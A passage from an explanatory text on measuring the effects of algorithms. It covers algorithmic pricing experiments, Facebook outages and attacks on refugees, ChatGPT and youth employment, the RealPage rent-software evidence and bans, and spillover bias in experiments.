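Laboratory evidence suggests that the effect depends on who adopts. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) had 300 participants act as firms, with each pair of firms selling identical goods to 60 simulated customers. Customers would pay up to 4 and bought from the cheaper firm. If both firms charged 4, each earned 120 a round. If only one cut its price to 3, it won every customer and earned 180.

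One hundred participants set their own prices. Another hundred could let an algorithm set their prices for a whole game, and the rest could see its recommendations and override them. The algorithm had learned to collude by playing against copies of itself. It charged 4 until its rival deviated, dropped to 1 as punishment, and returned to 4 once both firms had charged 1. A firm that undercut it therefore earned 180 in that round and about 30 in the next, compared with 240 for cooperating in both.

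Adoption ranged from 45% to 86% across the games and was higher when people could override the algorithm. In the first of five games, prices were highest among those who could delegate fully. By the last game, prices were significantly higher in the group with no algorithm than in either group that had one. Participants had repeatedly overridden the recommendations or undercut the algorithm's prices, which discouraged others from using it.

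This conflicts with the German results less than it seems to. If 60% of participants adopt independently, both members of a pair adopt only 36% of the time, and in Germany too, markets with only one adopter saw no rise. The software's developers also say that most stations let it run without human intervention, unlike the participants who only took recommendations. Together, the two studies suggest that the almost 40% rise comes from universal adoption in a small market, and that merely putting such software on sale has a much smaller average effect.

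### What a Facebook outage removes

An outage comes closer than a subsidy to a change that nobody in the study controls. Müller and Schwarz (2021), in *Fanning the flames of hate*, used outages to test whether Facebook contributed to attacks on refugees in Germany. A strong rival explanation is that towns where many people follow far-right pages may be more hostile to refugees with or without Facebook.

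Müller and Schwarz's 2019 draft covers 3,335 anti-refugee incidents, from graffiti to arson, in 4,466 municipalities over 111 weeks from January 2015. The economists measured how heated the subject was each week by counting posts about refugees on the Facebook page of the AfD, a party opposed to immigration. They measured a town's exposure by the share of its residents who were active on that page. In weeks with many such posts, attacks rose more in more exposed towns.

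They then looked at two kinds of outage. Programming or server faults took Facebook down across Germany in nine of the 111 weeks. Other websites still worked, refugees still lived in the same towns, and residents' opinions of them had presumably not changed overnight, but the link between posts and extra attacks in high-use towns disappeared in those weeks. The link also disappeared in single towns that lost their internet connection while the national argument about refugees went on. Each kind of outage helps with an explanation the other leaves open. Some other national event could have coincided with a Facebook outage, but it couldn't explain why the link disappeared only in the towns that had lost their connection. Local failures cut off other websites too, but those still worked during the Facebook outages.

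Local failures provide limited evidence. The draft's summary figures imply about 300 cases of a town losing its connection for a week, and the average town had about seven attacks per 1,000 weeks. If losing the connection had no effect, those 300 cases would have produced only about two attacks. The Facebook outages affected some 40,000 town-weeks, which at the same rate would have produced about 270 attacks, so they provide most of the evidence.

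The economists ran several other checks. Internet failures reduced attacks only through social media use, so the reduction was probably not because potential attackers were busy restoring their connections. The AfD's posts about other subjects, such as the European Union, did not predict attacks. The results also held when the economists measured Facebook use by the number of local followers of a page about Nutella, which has little to do with politics.

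Müller and Schwarz describe Facebook as spreading hostile feeling that had other sources, which makes it a channel in the sense used here. An outage removes everything on Facebook at once, including the ranked feed, private messages and any groups where attackers make plans. So this study, like the one on Facebook's arrival at colleges, is evidence about the platform, not the ranking algorithm. A short outage also doesn't undo what people read in earlier months, and trials that switch a feed off have the same limit.

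### ChatGPT and entry-level jobs

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it became available to firms across the American economy on the same day, so there were no late adopters to serve as controls. Researchers studying whether such tools have reduced hiring mostly use an exposure design. They rank occupations by how much of the work a language model could do, then compare changes in employment between more and less exposed occupations.

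This is difference-in-differences with degrees of exposure in place of adoption, so it too depends on parallel trends. It also measures only the gap between the two sets of occupations, which would be zero if AI cut hiring equally in every occupation.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) applied the design to ADP payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million American workers. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth still grew by about 4%. Firms had hired fewer young people rather than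 dismissing more.

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, argue that higher interest rates are a better explanation. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI, but their evidence on timing is a problem for the AI explanation regardless of who presents it. Job postings in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT was released. The Federal Reserve began raising rates at about the same time, and raised them by more than 5 percentage points in under a year and a half, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance and professional services, compared with under 2% in the least exposed fifth, and Iscenko and Curto Millet consider these sectors especially sensitive to rates. Almost half of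 the fall in young people's employment in software and customer service had happened by June 2023, before OpenAI offered a version of ChatGPT for large companies that August.

They also show how a general hiring freeze can look as if it targeted young workers. Suppose an occupation employs 100 people at each age from 22 to 65, and for a year it neither hires nor dismisses anyone. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks from 400 to 300. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them as others age out. If the freeze was hardest in exposed occupations, employment would fall sharply among young exposed workers and in no other group, even if AI had no effect.

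Brynjolfsson and his co-authors reply that occupations exposed to AI are, on average, less exposed to interest rates. Construction, for example, depends heavily on borrowing and little on language models. In a sample of firms followed from 2018, employment of young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell 17.9 points relative to the least exposed fifth, and adjusting for interest-rate exposure only changes this to 17.8. However, their measure of interest-rate exposure comes from rate changes before 2020, mostly captures effects on goods-producing industries, and doesn't distinguish young workers from old.

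Fortune (2026) reports that other critics attribute the gap to over-hiring by technology firms during the pandemic, but leaving out technology firms or computer occupations barely changes it. Over-hiring elsewhere is harder to rule out, because young people's employment in exposed occupations did boom relative to other occupations, peaking about 13 points higher in mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points, so the end of the boom explains about 13 points and leaves about 17 unexplained.

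Brynjolfsson and his co-authors treat the gap's continued growth, long after interest rates peaked, as evidence for the AI explanation. The ageing argument weakens this evidence. If hiring dropped in spring 2022 and never recovered, the group aged 22 to 25 would keep shrinking for up to four years, until the last people hired before the drop had turned 26. But anyone who attributes the gap to interest rates still has to explain why hiring stayed low after rates came down.

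Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation makes the biggest difference. It halves the gap, from about 18 points to 9, and the smaller figure is only weakly significant. Which estimate is better depends on why graduate occupations did worse, and the payroll records don't show that. If the cause was something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, education is a confounder and 9 is better. If employers need fewer graduates because language models are good at what universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect, and 18 is better.

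The two sides have moved closer on the early period. In their February note *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and his co-authors accepted that, once they control for changes in each firm's total employment, the decline becomes significant only in 2024. They also accepted that other factors probably explain at least part of the earlier fall. By August they were reporting in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that estimates with these controls had become more sensitive to technical choices. They call their findings descriptive and say they do not estimate a causal effect.

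National surveys show smaller changes than payroll records. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13.2 points relative to the least exposed in the ADP payroll records, but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a fall that could be due to chance. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found that graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 did not jump compared with earlier summers. Nor did it rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees, even when people who wanted a job but weren't looking were counted as unemployed. The unemployment result doesn't directly contradict the payroll finding, since a graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop is still employed. But it does make a large effect on young graduates'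 overall chances of finding work less likely.

As of late 2026, the payroll evidence makes it plausible that AI has reduced entry-level hiring in exposed occupations since about 2024, but it is not established how large the effect is or whether it holds across the economy. Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't would be more direct. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite a Danish study that did so and found no effect on earnings or hours. But firms choose whether to adopt, so the comparison brings back selection bias. It could also miss jobs lost at firms that compete with the adopters.

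## Rent-setting software: better forecasts or coordinated prices

Rent-setting software may help each landlord follow the market, or it may set rents as if all its clients were a single landlord. Economists have studied it with several of the methods described so far, including a staggered rollout and an instrument, and have added a model of what landlords would charge with and without competition between them.

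### What the software takes in and recommends

RealPage developed one such product, YieldStar, and now sells a newer version called AI Revenue Management. It bought a rival product, Lease Rent Options (LRO), in December 2017. Calder-Wang and Kim calculate from RealPage's published usage rates that the products cover about 4.2 million American flats. That is a tenth of all rented homes, but over 30% of those in buildings with 20 or more units.

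The software uses a building's own leases and vacancies, along with rent data pooled from many landlords, to forecast supply and demand. It then recommends a rent for each type of flat and length of lease. RealPage says a building's own supply and demand matter much more than competitors' rents. It uses the pooled data, with names removed, to estimate the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage of tenants a landlord loses by raising the rent 1%.

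Managers don't have to follow the recommended rents, but they reportedly accept 80% to 90% of them. In its 2024 lawsuit against RealPage, the Justice Department alleged that the company made rejecting them laborious. According to the Council of Economic Advisers' summary of the complaint, RealPage pressed clients to accept recommendations automatically and required anyone who rejected one to give a business reason for each floor plan.

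The two accounts differ over whether the software uses the elasticity of demand for one landlord's flats or for all its clients' flats together. Suppose a landlord has 100 flats that rent for $1,800 a month and cost $1,200 each to run, and a 1% rise would drive away three tenants. The extra $18 brings in $1,746 from the 97 who stay, but the landlord loses $600 of profit on each of the three who leave, or $1,800. A landlord acting alone would leave the rent unchanged. Now suppose one of the three moves to a building whose owner uses the same software and also earns $600 a month from each tenant. The clients as a group then lose only $1,200 from the departures, so the rise earns them an extra $546 a month. Software that maximised its clients' joint profit would recommend it.

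Better forecasts could also raise rents in a boom, because the landlord would learn earlier that $1,800 was too low. In a slump, better forecasts would lower rents. Outsiders cannot see which elasticity the software uses, so Calder-Wang and Kim worked out what each explanation implies for rents and occupancy.

| | Adopters compared with non-adopters, in a slump | Adopters compared with non-adopters, in a recovery | Adopters with more neighbours on the same software |
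|---|---|---|---|
| Better forecasts | Lower rents, fuller buildings | Higher rents, emptier buildings | Rents and occupancy move in the same direction |
| Coordinated prices | Equal or higher rents, emptier buildings | Equal or higher rents, emptier buildings | Higher rents, emptier buildings |

Adopters would charge higher rents in a recovery whether the software improved their forecasts or coordinated their prices, so higher rents among adopters in good years are not evidence of coordination. The software could also do both.

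### Adopters in a slump and in a recovery

Calder-Wang and Kim gathered the adoption dates by hand from conference surveys, press releases and managers' social media pages. They matched the dates to yearly rents and occupancy in about 37,000 buildings across 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. Then they compared adopters with non-adopters of similar quality in the same area, using Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator.

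In 2009, at the bottom of the recession, landlords using the software charged about 3.7% less rent than they would have without it, or $56 less on a $1,500 flat. By 2015 they charged about 2.7% more, or $41. The estimated effects for 2008 and 2010 were also negative, but small enough to be due to chance. Landlords who adopted the software in 2008 or 2009 cut their rents afterwards, while those who adopted it in 2010 or 2011 raised theirs. A single average across all years would have hidden these opposite effects.

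Calder-Wang and Kim call adopters' lower rents during the recession strong evidence that the software makes prices more responsive. Coordination alone would not have lowered rents. Adopters' rents also fell most where unemployment rose most.

The evidence on occupancy is weaker. Better forecasts should have filled adopters' buildings in 2009, but the estimated gain was only 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points and was statistically significant only in the older type of regression. When Calder-Wang and Kim used their instrument, a manager's exposure to the software in other areas, they estimated an implausible 16% fall in rents in 2009 and no rise in occupancy. This could mean that demand for adopters' buildings, which are newer and more luxurious, fell more in the recession than demand for other buildings. Comparing buildings of similar quality reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Responsiveness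 remains the likelier explanation, since the rent results hold up across several comparison groups.

### Neighbourhoods where many landlords use the same software

Next, Calder-Wang and Kim compared adopters in neighbourhoods where few other flats used the same software with adopters in neighbourhoods where many did. They tracked each building over time, so permanent differences between neighbourhoods do not bias the comparison.

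| Change when the share of local flats on the same software rises from 10% to 50% | YieldStar | LRO |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters' rents | +1.6% | +2.8% |
| Adopters' occupancy | −1.6 points | −2.2 points |

Better forecasts alone cannot produce both higher rents and more empty flats as adoption spreads. In a boom, landlords without the software are slow to raise rents, so they attract tenants who would otherwise have rented from adopters. As more landlords adopt it, fewer cheap flats are left, and existing adopters get higher rents and more tenants. In a slump, wider adoption lowers both. Coordinating landlords charge more and accept more empty flats because each is willing to lose some tenants to the others.

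Rising demand in popular districts is also an unlikely explanation, since it would raise occupancy along with rents. A shared increase in costs is harder to rule out, because if property taxes or insurance premiums went up in the districts where adoption was spreading, landlords there would charge more and lose tenants without any coordination.

YieldStar's estimated effect on rents is also less robust than the other results. It halved and could have been due to chance when Calder-Wang and Kim compared only neighbourhoods within the same part of a city. LRO's effect on rents and the falls in occupancy for both products remained statistically significant.

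### Testing which kind of landlord would charge these rents

To separate coordination from costs, Calder-Wang and Kim modelled how renters choose between buildings in ten cities, including Atlanta, Los Angeles and Seattle. They combined rents and occupancy with census data on which households live in which kinds of flat. In their model, a building that raises its rent by 1% loses an average of 3.26% of its tenants. Of those who leave, 79% move to homes outside the database, such as houses and small buildings, and 21% move to another building in it.

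They used these figures to calculate the most profitable markup, which is the difference between the rent and the cost of supplying the flat. They did this under two assumptions, that each owner maximises its own profit and that all users of the same software maximise their joint profit. Nobody observes the true cost, so either assumption can fit any rent if paired with a suitable cost. They therefore tested which assumption requires more plausible costs.

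Suppose two similar buildings, A and B, have equally close rivals, but only B uses the same software as its rivals.

| | Rent | Markup if owners compete | Implied cost | Markup if users coordinate | Implied cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building A | $1,700 | $500 | $1,200 | $500 | $1,200 |
| Building B | $1,740 | $500 | $1,240 | $540 | $1,200 |

If the owners compete, B must cost $40 more to run, although nothing about the building explains why. One such case could be a coincidence, but if implied costs are higher across thousands of buildings wherever coordination would raise the markup, coordination is the better explanation. Calder-Wang and Kim predicted the difference in markups from how closely each building resembles its rivals in age, quality and number of bedrooms. These features of other buildings should affect a building's markup but not its costs, so they serve as instruments.

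A positive test statistic favours coordination, and values above 1.96 are again significant. For 2009 to 2017, the results table gives 2.82 for YieldStar and 2.21 for LRO, while the text gives slightly higher figures. The statistic for coordination between users of the two products is only 0.46. After RealPage bought LRO, the statistic for full coordination among all clients is 1.48, though partial coordination still fits the data significantly better than competition does.

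The merger was a possible natural experiment. If it had led the two groups of clients to coordinate, rents should have risen most where YieldStar and LRO had each held a large share. Calder-Wang and Kim found no such effect in the following year. This could mean there was no coordination for the merger to extend. But RealPage says it kept the two databases separate, in which case the merger changed little.

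The conduct test only ranks two models, so the better one may still be wrong. It also doesn't show how coordination arises. RealPage could have programmed the software to maximize joint profit, but Calder-Wang and Kim list more innocent possibilities, such as a naive estimate from past rents and vacancies that makes tenants seem less sensitive to price than they are. The software would then recommend rents that are too high. Calder-Wang and Kim say their findings cannot settle whether anyone broke the law.

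The result for LRO is also a puzzle. The Justice Department says in its complaint that LRO doesn't need the same type and quantity of non-public data from competitors as YieldStar. Yet the test favours coordination among LRO's users too, and their rents rise more steeply with local adoption. Either pooled private data is not the main cause, or the method is detecting something other than coordination, such as costs that LRO's clients share. Remedies that restrict private data would do little if the effect comes from elsewhere.

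*Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) examines an explanation that the conduct test leaves out. Sharing information can change the rents landlords charge even if each still competes. The preliminary draft works out which costs would be consistent with the observed rents under any such sharing. Rents too high to fit any of these costs would require something beyond information sharing, such as landlords punishing those who undercut them.

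### The size of the effect

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that if users of the same software did coordinate, the coordination added $24.90 a month to the average adopter's rent in 2019, or 1.4% of $1,798. The effect ranges from under $9 in the lowest quarter of markets to over $36 in the highest. Across 4.2 million flats, the average comes to about $105 million a month, or $1.26 billion a year, though the paper gives $1.5 billion. The calculation also applies an average from ten large cities to the whole country.

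In slides for a Federal Trade Commission conference the same month, Calder-Wang and Kim instead gave $53, their estimate for 2019 if all of the merged company's clients had coordinated with one another. The conduct test did not establish that they all had, so the $25 figure is better supported.

Neither figure is the software's whole effect on rents. According to the model, non-adopters set markups about 50% above the profit-maximizing level from 2009 to 2011 and 20% to 30% below it from 2012 to 2019. Software that corrected these mistakes would have lowered rents in the slump and raised them in the recovery, even without coordination. In Seattle, these corrections lowered adopters' rents in 2009 by more than coordination raised them, but by 2019 both were raising rents.

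In 2015, the software raised adopters' rents by 2.7%, and the estimated coordination markup was 1.3%. Coordination may therefore account for about half of the increase, though this comparison is rough because the samples differ and non-adopters who followed adopters' prices would distort the 2.7% figure. Competition law is mainly concerned with the part due to coordination, although tenants pay the whole increase.

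### Why the Council of Economic Advisers found $70

In December 2024 the Council of Economic Advisers estimated that coordination cost tenants in buildings with RealPage's software $70 a month, or 4% of rent, for a total of $3.8 billion in 2023. The monthly figure is nearly three times Calder-Wang and Kim's. The Council relied on an earlier draft of their paper for evidence that coordination occurs, and calculated only how much it would cost.

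The difference between the $70 and $25 estimates most likely comes from how the Council estimated the demand facing a group of landlords. Both estimates measure what coordination would add, so assuming coordination doesn't explain the difference. Rent levels don't explain it either, because $70 is 4% of $1,750, which is close to the average rent in Calder-Wang and Kim's sample.

The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) explains the method. The 2024 draft gave an elasticity of −4.79 for a single building and −1.93 for all apartments together. The Council drew a straight line between the two, according to the share of a city's flats on each product. For a product with 22% of the flats,

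group elasticity = −4.79 + 0.22 × (4.79 − 1.93) = −4.16

The most profitable markup is the rent divided by the size of the elasticity. At a rent of $1,750, the markup is $421, which implies a cost of $1,329. A landlord with the same cost and an elasticity of −4.79 would charge $1,680, so coordination adds $70 to the rent.

The line contains an assumption that about 60% of tenants who leave one building move to another in the same market, since a 1% rent rise drives away 4.79% of tenants if a single building makes it but only 1.93% if every building does. In Calder-Wang and Kim's 2026 model, the figure is 21%. Suppose that 16% of those moving to another building choose one on the same software. Then about 10% of all leavers stay with the software's clients under the Council's assumption, and about 3% under the newer estimate. With a competitive markup of $550, coordination would add about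 $58 in the first case and $19 in the second.

This rough calculation accounts for most of the gap, but the 21% is open to doubt. The 2026 paper also reports an elasticity of −1.30 for all the buildings in its database. Comparing that with −3.26 for one building again implies about 60%, which is hard to reconcile with 21%. The $25 comes from the model's detailed estimates of where renters go, so it depends on the 21% being right.

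Axios' *Pricing software adds billions to rental costs, White House says* (2024) reported RealPage's complaint that the Council had never contacted it. The Council acknowledges a more basic limit, which is that its estimate assumes landlords would compete without the software. It says that if they would have coordinated anyway, the cost should not be attributed to algorithmic pricing.

### Whether nearly full buildings can gain from coordination

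Doane, Froeb and colleagues argue in *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case* that coordination could barely raise rents because American apartment buildings are nearly full. Average occupancy was 94.3% in February 2026. In the earlier example, the clients gained because one of the three departing tenants moved to another client's building. If that building had been full, the tenant would have gone elsewhere and the gain would have disappeared.

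*Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over*, a 2026 working paper by Luke Froeb, Steven Tschantz and Daniel Sokol, argues that the software can lower rents in two ways. A landlord who knows which rivals have empty flats will cut rents to compete with them, and the rivals will respond. Better forecasts also make it less worthwhile to hold a flat empty in the hope of a richer tenant. The paper simulates landlords who know only their own occupancy, who know everyone's, or who maximise joint profit. Froeb and Tschantz disclose that they have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases, which is a reason to check the argument against data but not to dismiss it.

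The argument is mostly about the size of the effect, on which the two sides nearly agree. Doane and colleagues accept about 1.5% of rent, from Calder-Wang and Kim's 2024 draft, as the best published estimate, and try to explain why it is so far below the double-digit overcharges typical of cartels. Outside competition is enough to explain the gap, without full buildings. The software's clients hold about a third of the flats in the database, and most tenants who leave one of its buildings leave the database altogether. A cartel with so many outside competitors could not charge much more than they do.

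The evidence gives less support to the claim that shared information lowers rents. Calder-Wang and Kim found that adopters surrounded by other adopters had higher rents and emptier buildings, the opposite of what we would expect if lowering rents were the main effect. From 2012 onwards, adopters also had lower occupancy than non-adopters, though better forecasts were supposed to raise it.

The objection is stronger against the demand model. In Calder-Wang and Kim's model, a landlord's costs rise steeply as its building fills up, but renters can still choose a building with no vacancies. This probably overstates how many tenants move between the software's clients, and therefore the $25. But a 200-flat building at 94.3% occupancy has about 11 empty flats, enough for the few tenants who would leave a nearby building over a small rent increase.

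The two sides also disagree about timing. Calder-Wang and Kim treat rents as set once a year, because a day's vacancy matters little on a 12-month lease. For Froeb and his co-authors, timing is central, because letting a flat today means giving up the chance of a better tenant next month. Running the conduct test separately in markets with many vacancies and markets with few would help decide between them. If Froeb and his co-authors are right, signs of coordination should mostly disappear in the markets with few vacancies.

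### Settlements without a finding

The Justice Department and RealPage proposed a settlement on 24 November 2025. It requires RealPage to stop using competitors' non-public information when it generates recommendations, remove features that limit price cuts, and keep discussions based on non-public data out of its user meetings. According to Doane and colleagues, RealPage may use only data at least 12 months old and may not model areas smaller than a state. RealPage paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing. Doane and colleagues object that the terms remove the recent local information that makes landlords compete. The result for LRO suggests that coordination may not depend on this information, which is a separate concern.

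The renters' settlements don't measure the harm either, because a defendant might pay to avoid a trial whether or not its software raised rents. According to Angeion Group, the fund of nearly $360 million is for tenants who rented in buildings with the software between October 2018 and November 2025. If the $25 markup had applied to 4.2 million flats throughout those 85 months, tenants would have overpaid by about $8.9 billion, of which the fund would cover 4%.

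A court may still have to decide whether the software coordinated prices. Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* reports that a federal judge ruled that the attorneys general of Washington DC and four states can seek fines and injunctions, but not damages for residents whose claims the renters' settlements already cover. Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that a judge has cancelled the March 2027 jury trial date in DC's own case.

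### The bans as a coming test

Cities and states have begun to ban such software on different dates, creating a staggered withdrawal. The dates below come mainly from a survey by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Litigation Expands Under New State and Local Laws* (2026). New York State's date comes from Bloomberg Government's *NY Algorithmic Rent Pricing Ban Goes Into Effect Under New Law* (2025), and California's comes from GlobeSt's *Decoding San Diego's New Apartment Rent Algorithm Ordinance* (2025).

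| Place | In force from |
|---|---|
| San Francisco | October 2024 |
| Philadelphia | February 2025 |
| San Diego | June 2025 |
| Seattle | July 2025 |
| New York State | 15 December 2025 |
| California | 1 January 2026 |
| Portland, Oregon | February 2026 |
| Minneapolis | March 2026 |
| Rockville, Maryland | January 2027 |

The laws differ in what they prohibit. San Francisco's covers software that uses competitors' non-public data. San Diego's also allows the use of public data, while California's state law is stricter, according to GlobeSt. RealPage has sued to overturn New York's law.

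Rising rents in places that banned the software don't show that the bans failed, though opponents already say they have. The Washington Examiner's *The tech ban driving up housing prices* (2026) notes that asking rents rose 7.3% in a year in New York City and 16.9% in San Francisco, and that both places had banned the software. It doesn't show what rents would have done without the bans, and New York's had been in force for only about half of that year. Rising rents may also have prompted the bans, since cities where rents are rising fast have the most reason to pass one.

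An invented example shows how rents can soar after a ban that worked.

| | Buildings that used the software | Other buildings |
|---|---|---|
| City with a ban | +15.0% | +16.5% |
| City without a ban | +5.0% | +5.0% |

Rents rose three times as fast in the first city, which banned the software, as in the second. But within the first city, rents in buildings that had used the software rose 1.5 percentage points less than in neighbouring buildings, while in the second city they rose equally in both kinds of building. If the other buildings did not respond to the ban, it lowered rent growth in the affected buildings by 1.5 percentage points.

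An effect of this size would be too small to see in citywide figures. If coordination adds 1.4% to rents in a third of a city's larger buildings, removing it lowers the average rent across all the larger buildings by about 0.5%. San Francisco's rents rose by more than 30 times that amount in a year. To detect the effect, a study would need rents for individual buildings and a record of which ones had used the software. No such study seems to have appeared yet.

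A ban makes the two accounts easier to tell apart in a slump than in a boom. In a boom, landlords who lost a good forecasting tool would be slower to raise rents, and landlords who stopped coordinating would lower them, so both accounts predict lower rents and fuller buildings than in comparable cities without a ban. In a slump, landlords who lost the tool would keep rents too high and lose tenants, while landlords who stopped coordinating would charge less and fill their buildings. San Francisco's boom makes it a poor place to tell the accounts apart, though it could still show whether the software raised rents at all.

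Changes to the software complicate the comparison between cities with and without bans. Morgan Lewis reports that several vendors have removed or restricted competitors' non-public data, and the federal settlement requires RealPage to do so everywhere. Landlords in cities without a ban may therefore have lost the same feature at about the same time, which would make a ban look ineffective. The bans in San Francisco and Philadelphia came well before the settlement, so the first months after those bans are probably the most informative.

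Some landlords may also have ignored the bans. In July and August 2026, tenants in San Francisco, San Diego, Seattle and Philadelphia sued, alleging that landlords used prohibited software. An economist should still compare all the buildings a ban covered with those it didn't, just as an analyst of a feed trial keeps people who refused their assigned feed in their original groups.

Morgan Lewis advises landlords to record which products they used at each property and when they switched off any prohibited function, because those dates will determine their liability. An economist could use the same records to find out when a landlord stopped using competitors' data at each building. Neither the date of a ban nor the landlord's subscription would show this.

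## Feedback and spillovers that distort the comparison

Most of the methods so far assume no interference, but a system often affects the comparison group too when both groups share a market.

Suppose half the landlords in a city adopt pricing software and raise their rents by $40 a month. Some of their tenants look for something cheaper, so demand for the other flats grows, and owners without the software raise their rents by $15. Without the software, no rents would have changed. An auditor who subtracts the second rise from the first gets an effect of $25, although every tenant is paying more and the average rise is $27.50. Assigning the software by coin toss wouldn't help, because the owners who didn't get it would still raise their rents as demand grew.

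The $15 is a spillover, an effect of the system on people or firms counted as not having it. In general,

measured difference = change for users − spillover onto non-users

The spillover here has the same sign as the effect, so the comparison understates what the software did. In this comparison, tenants whose landlords didn't use the software would seem to have lost nothing.

### When one applicant's gain is another's loss

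Competition for something scarce biases the comparison in the opposite direction. Suppose 1,000 equally qualified people apply for 100 jobs, so each has a 10% chance. An agency gives 500 of them, chosen at random, an AI tool that improves their applications. They get 70 of the jobs and the others get 30, so the success rates are 14% and 6%. The tool created no jobs, so the 8-point difference comes entirely from jobs shifting from one group to the other. If everyone had the tool, each applicant's chance would again be 10%.

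| | Pricing software | Application tool |
|---|---|---|
| Change for users | +$40 | +4 points |
| Change for non-users | +$15 | −4 points |
| Measured difference | $25 | 8 points |
| Average change for everyone | +$27.50 | 0 |

*Interference, Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation* (2021) explains this bias for online marketplaces. Untreated customers face more competition than they would if nobody had the new feature, and treated customers face less than they would if everybody had it. In the marketplace model of *Reducing Marketplace Interference Bias Via Shadow Prices* (2022), the simple comparison always overstates the effect of a full rollout if the feature helps every type of customer or harms every type.

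Spillovers can cause large errors in an experiment's estimate. *Experimental Design in Two-Sided Platforms* (2020) cites an auction experiment in which competition between bidders made the estimate wrong by a factor of two, and simulations in which a test of a new search algorithm overstated the algorithm's effect by 50%. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020) attributes at least 32.6% of the estimated effect in one Airbnb pricing experiment to spillovers. Another experiment of about the same size was too imprecise to confirm the bias.

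### Assigning whole markets

One remedy is to randomise whole cities, or clusters of similar products, instead of individuals. If a court assigned the pricing software to some cities and not others, landlords who followed their neighbours' rents would be in the same group as those neighbours, and the comparison would include the $15.

Assigning whole cities makes the estimate less precise. If the experiment covers 40 cities with 1,000 flats each, and 5% of the variation in rent changes is between cities, the variance of the estimate is 1 + 999 × 0.05, or about 51, times what it would be if the court assigned flats individually. The 40,000 flats then provide about as much information as 785 assigned individually. Treatment in one cluster can also affect homes in another. Airbnb guests, for example, compare homes that a researcher may have put in different clusters, and nobody has settled how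 best to identify the sellers who compete most closely.

Randomising markets alone gives the total effect, but doesn't show who gained and who lost. To find out, researchers can also vary the share of people treated in each market. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) did this in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, which studied a French programme that helped young, educated people find work. They randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets a treatment share of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and then randomly chose which job seekers to assign to the programme. Researchers can then compare untreated people in a 50% market with people in a 0% market, where the programme could not have affected them. In the invented case, this comparison would show that applicants without the tool had fallen from 10% to 6%.

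After eight months, people assigned to the programme were significantly more likely to have a stable job than those who were not. But Crépon and colleagues found that the gains faded and seem to have come partly at the expense of untreated job seekers, especially in weak labour markets. The programme had very little net benefit, though it would have looked like a success in an ordinary trial.

A similar test of an AI system had a better result. In a preliminary paper, *How can AI improve search and matching?*, Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot (2023) tested a job recommender on Sweden's largest online job board. They randomised which of 1.9 million job seekers saw recommendations and which of 605,000 vacancies could appear in them. They also left a random set of local markets out of the experiment. Employment was about 0.7% higher among job seekers who saw recommendations.

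The study measured crowding among people who saw no recommendations. They applied equally often to promoted and unpromoted vacancies but were 1.5% less likely to end up working in the promoted ones, where they had more rivals. Crowding reduced a 2% gain in employment at the recommended jobs by only about 0.05 points. The recommender may have displaced fewer people than the French programme because it also directed job seekers to overlooked vacancies, and its effects were larger for less popular ones. However, firms with more promoted vacancies did not hire significantly more people, so some displacement may have been too small for the experiment to detect.

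These designs need many separate markets, as well as data on people who never got the system, which the pymetrics records don't contain.

### Switching the system on and off

A company that operates in only one market can run a switchback experiment, randomising time periods instead and turning the system on for everyone in some periods and off in others. All competitors have the system at the same time, so none of them can serve as a contaminated control, but the effects of one period can carry over into the next.

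*Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) describes the resulting trade-off between switching often, which keeps the "on" and "off" periods comparable, and waiting long enough for earlier effects to fade. Suppose an owner of petrol stations tests pricing software for 52 weeks, and its effect on customers takes three days to fade. If each period lasts a week and the analyst discards the first three days, the test has 52 random assignments but loses 43% of its data. With four-week periods, the test loses only 11% of its data but has just 13 assignments. Recording millions of prices doesn't make up for having so few assignments, as *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) points out, because the owner randomised whole periods rather than individual prices.

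Drivers who expect the software to be off next week might also wait to fill up. Slow effects are a more serious problem. Weekly switching would probably have missed the rise in margins at German petrol stations, which took about a year to appear. It would be just as unsuitable for rents fixed by 12-month leases.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Spillovers also occur over time through the system's training data. A recommender learns from what people watched, but they watched it partly because an earlier version recommended it.

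In an invented app, 30% of users would watch a certain video if the app gave it no prominence. The app makes videos more prominent the more popular it expects them to be, and each extra point of predicted viewing adds half a point of actual viewing:

actual share = 30% + 0.5 × predicted share

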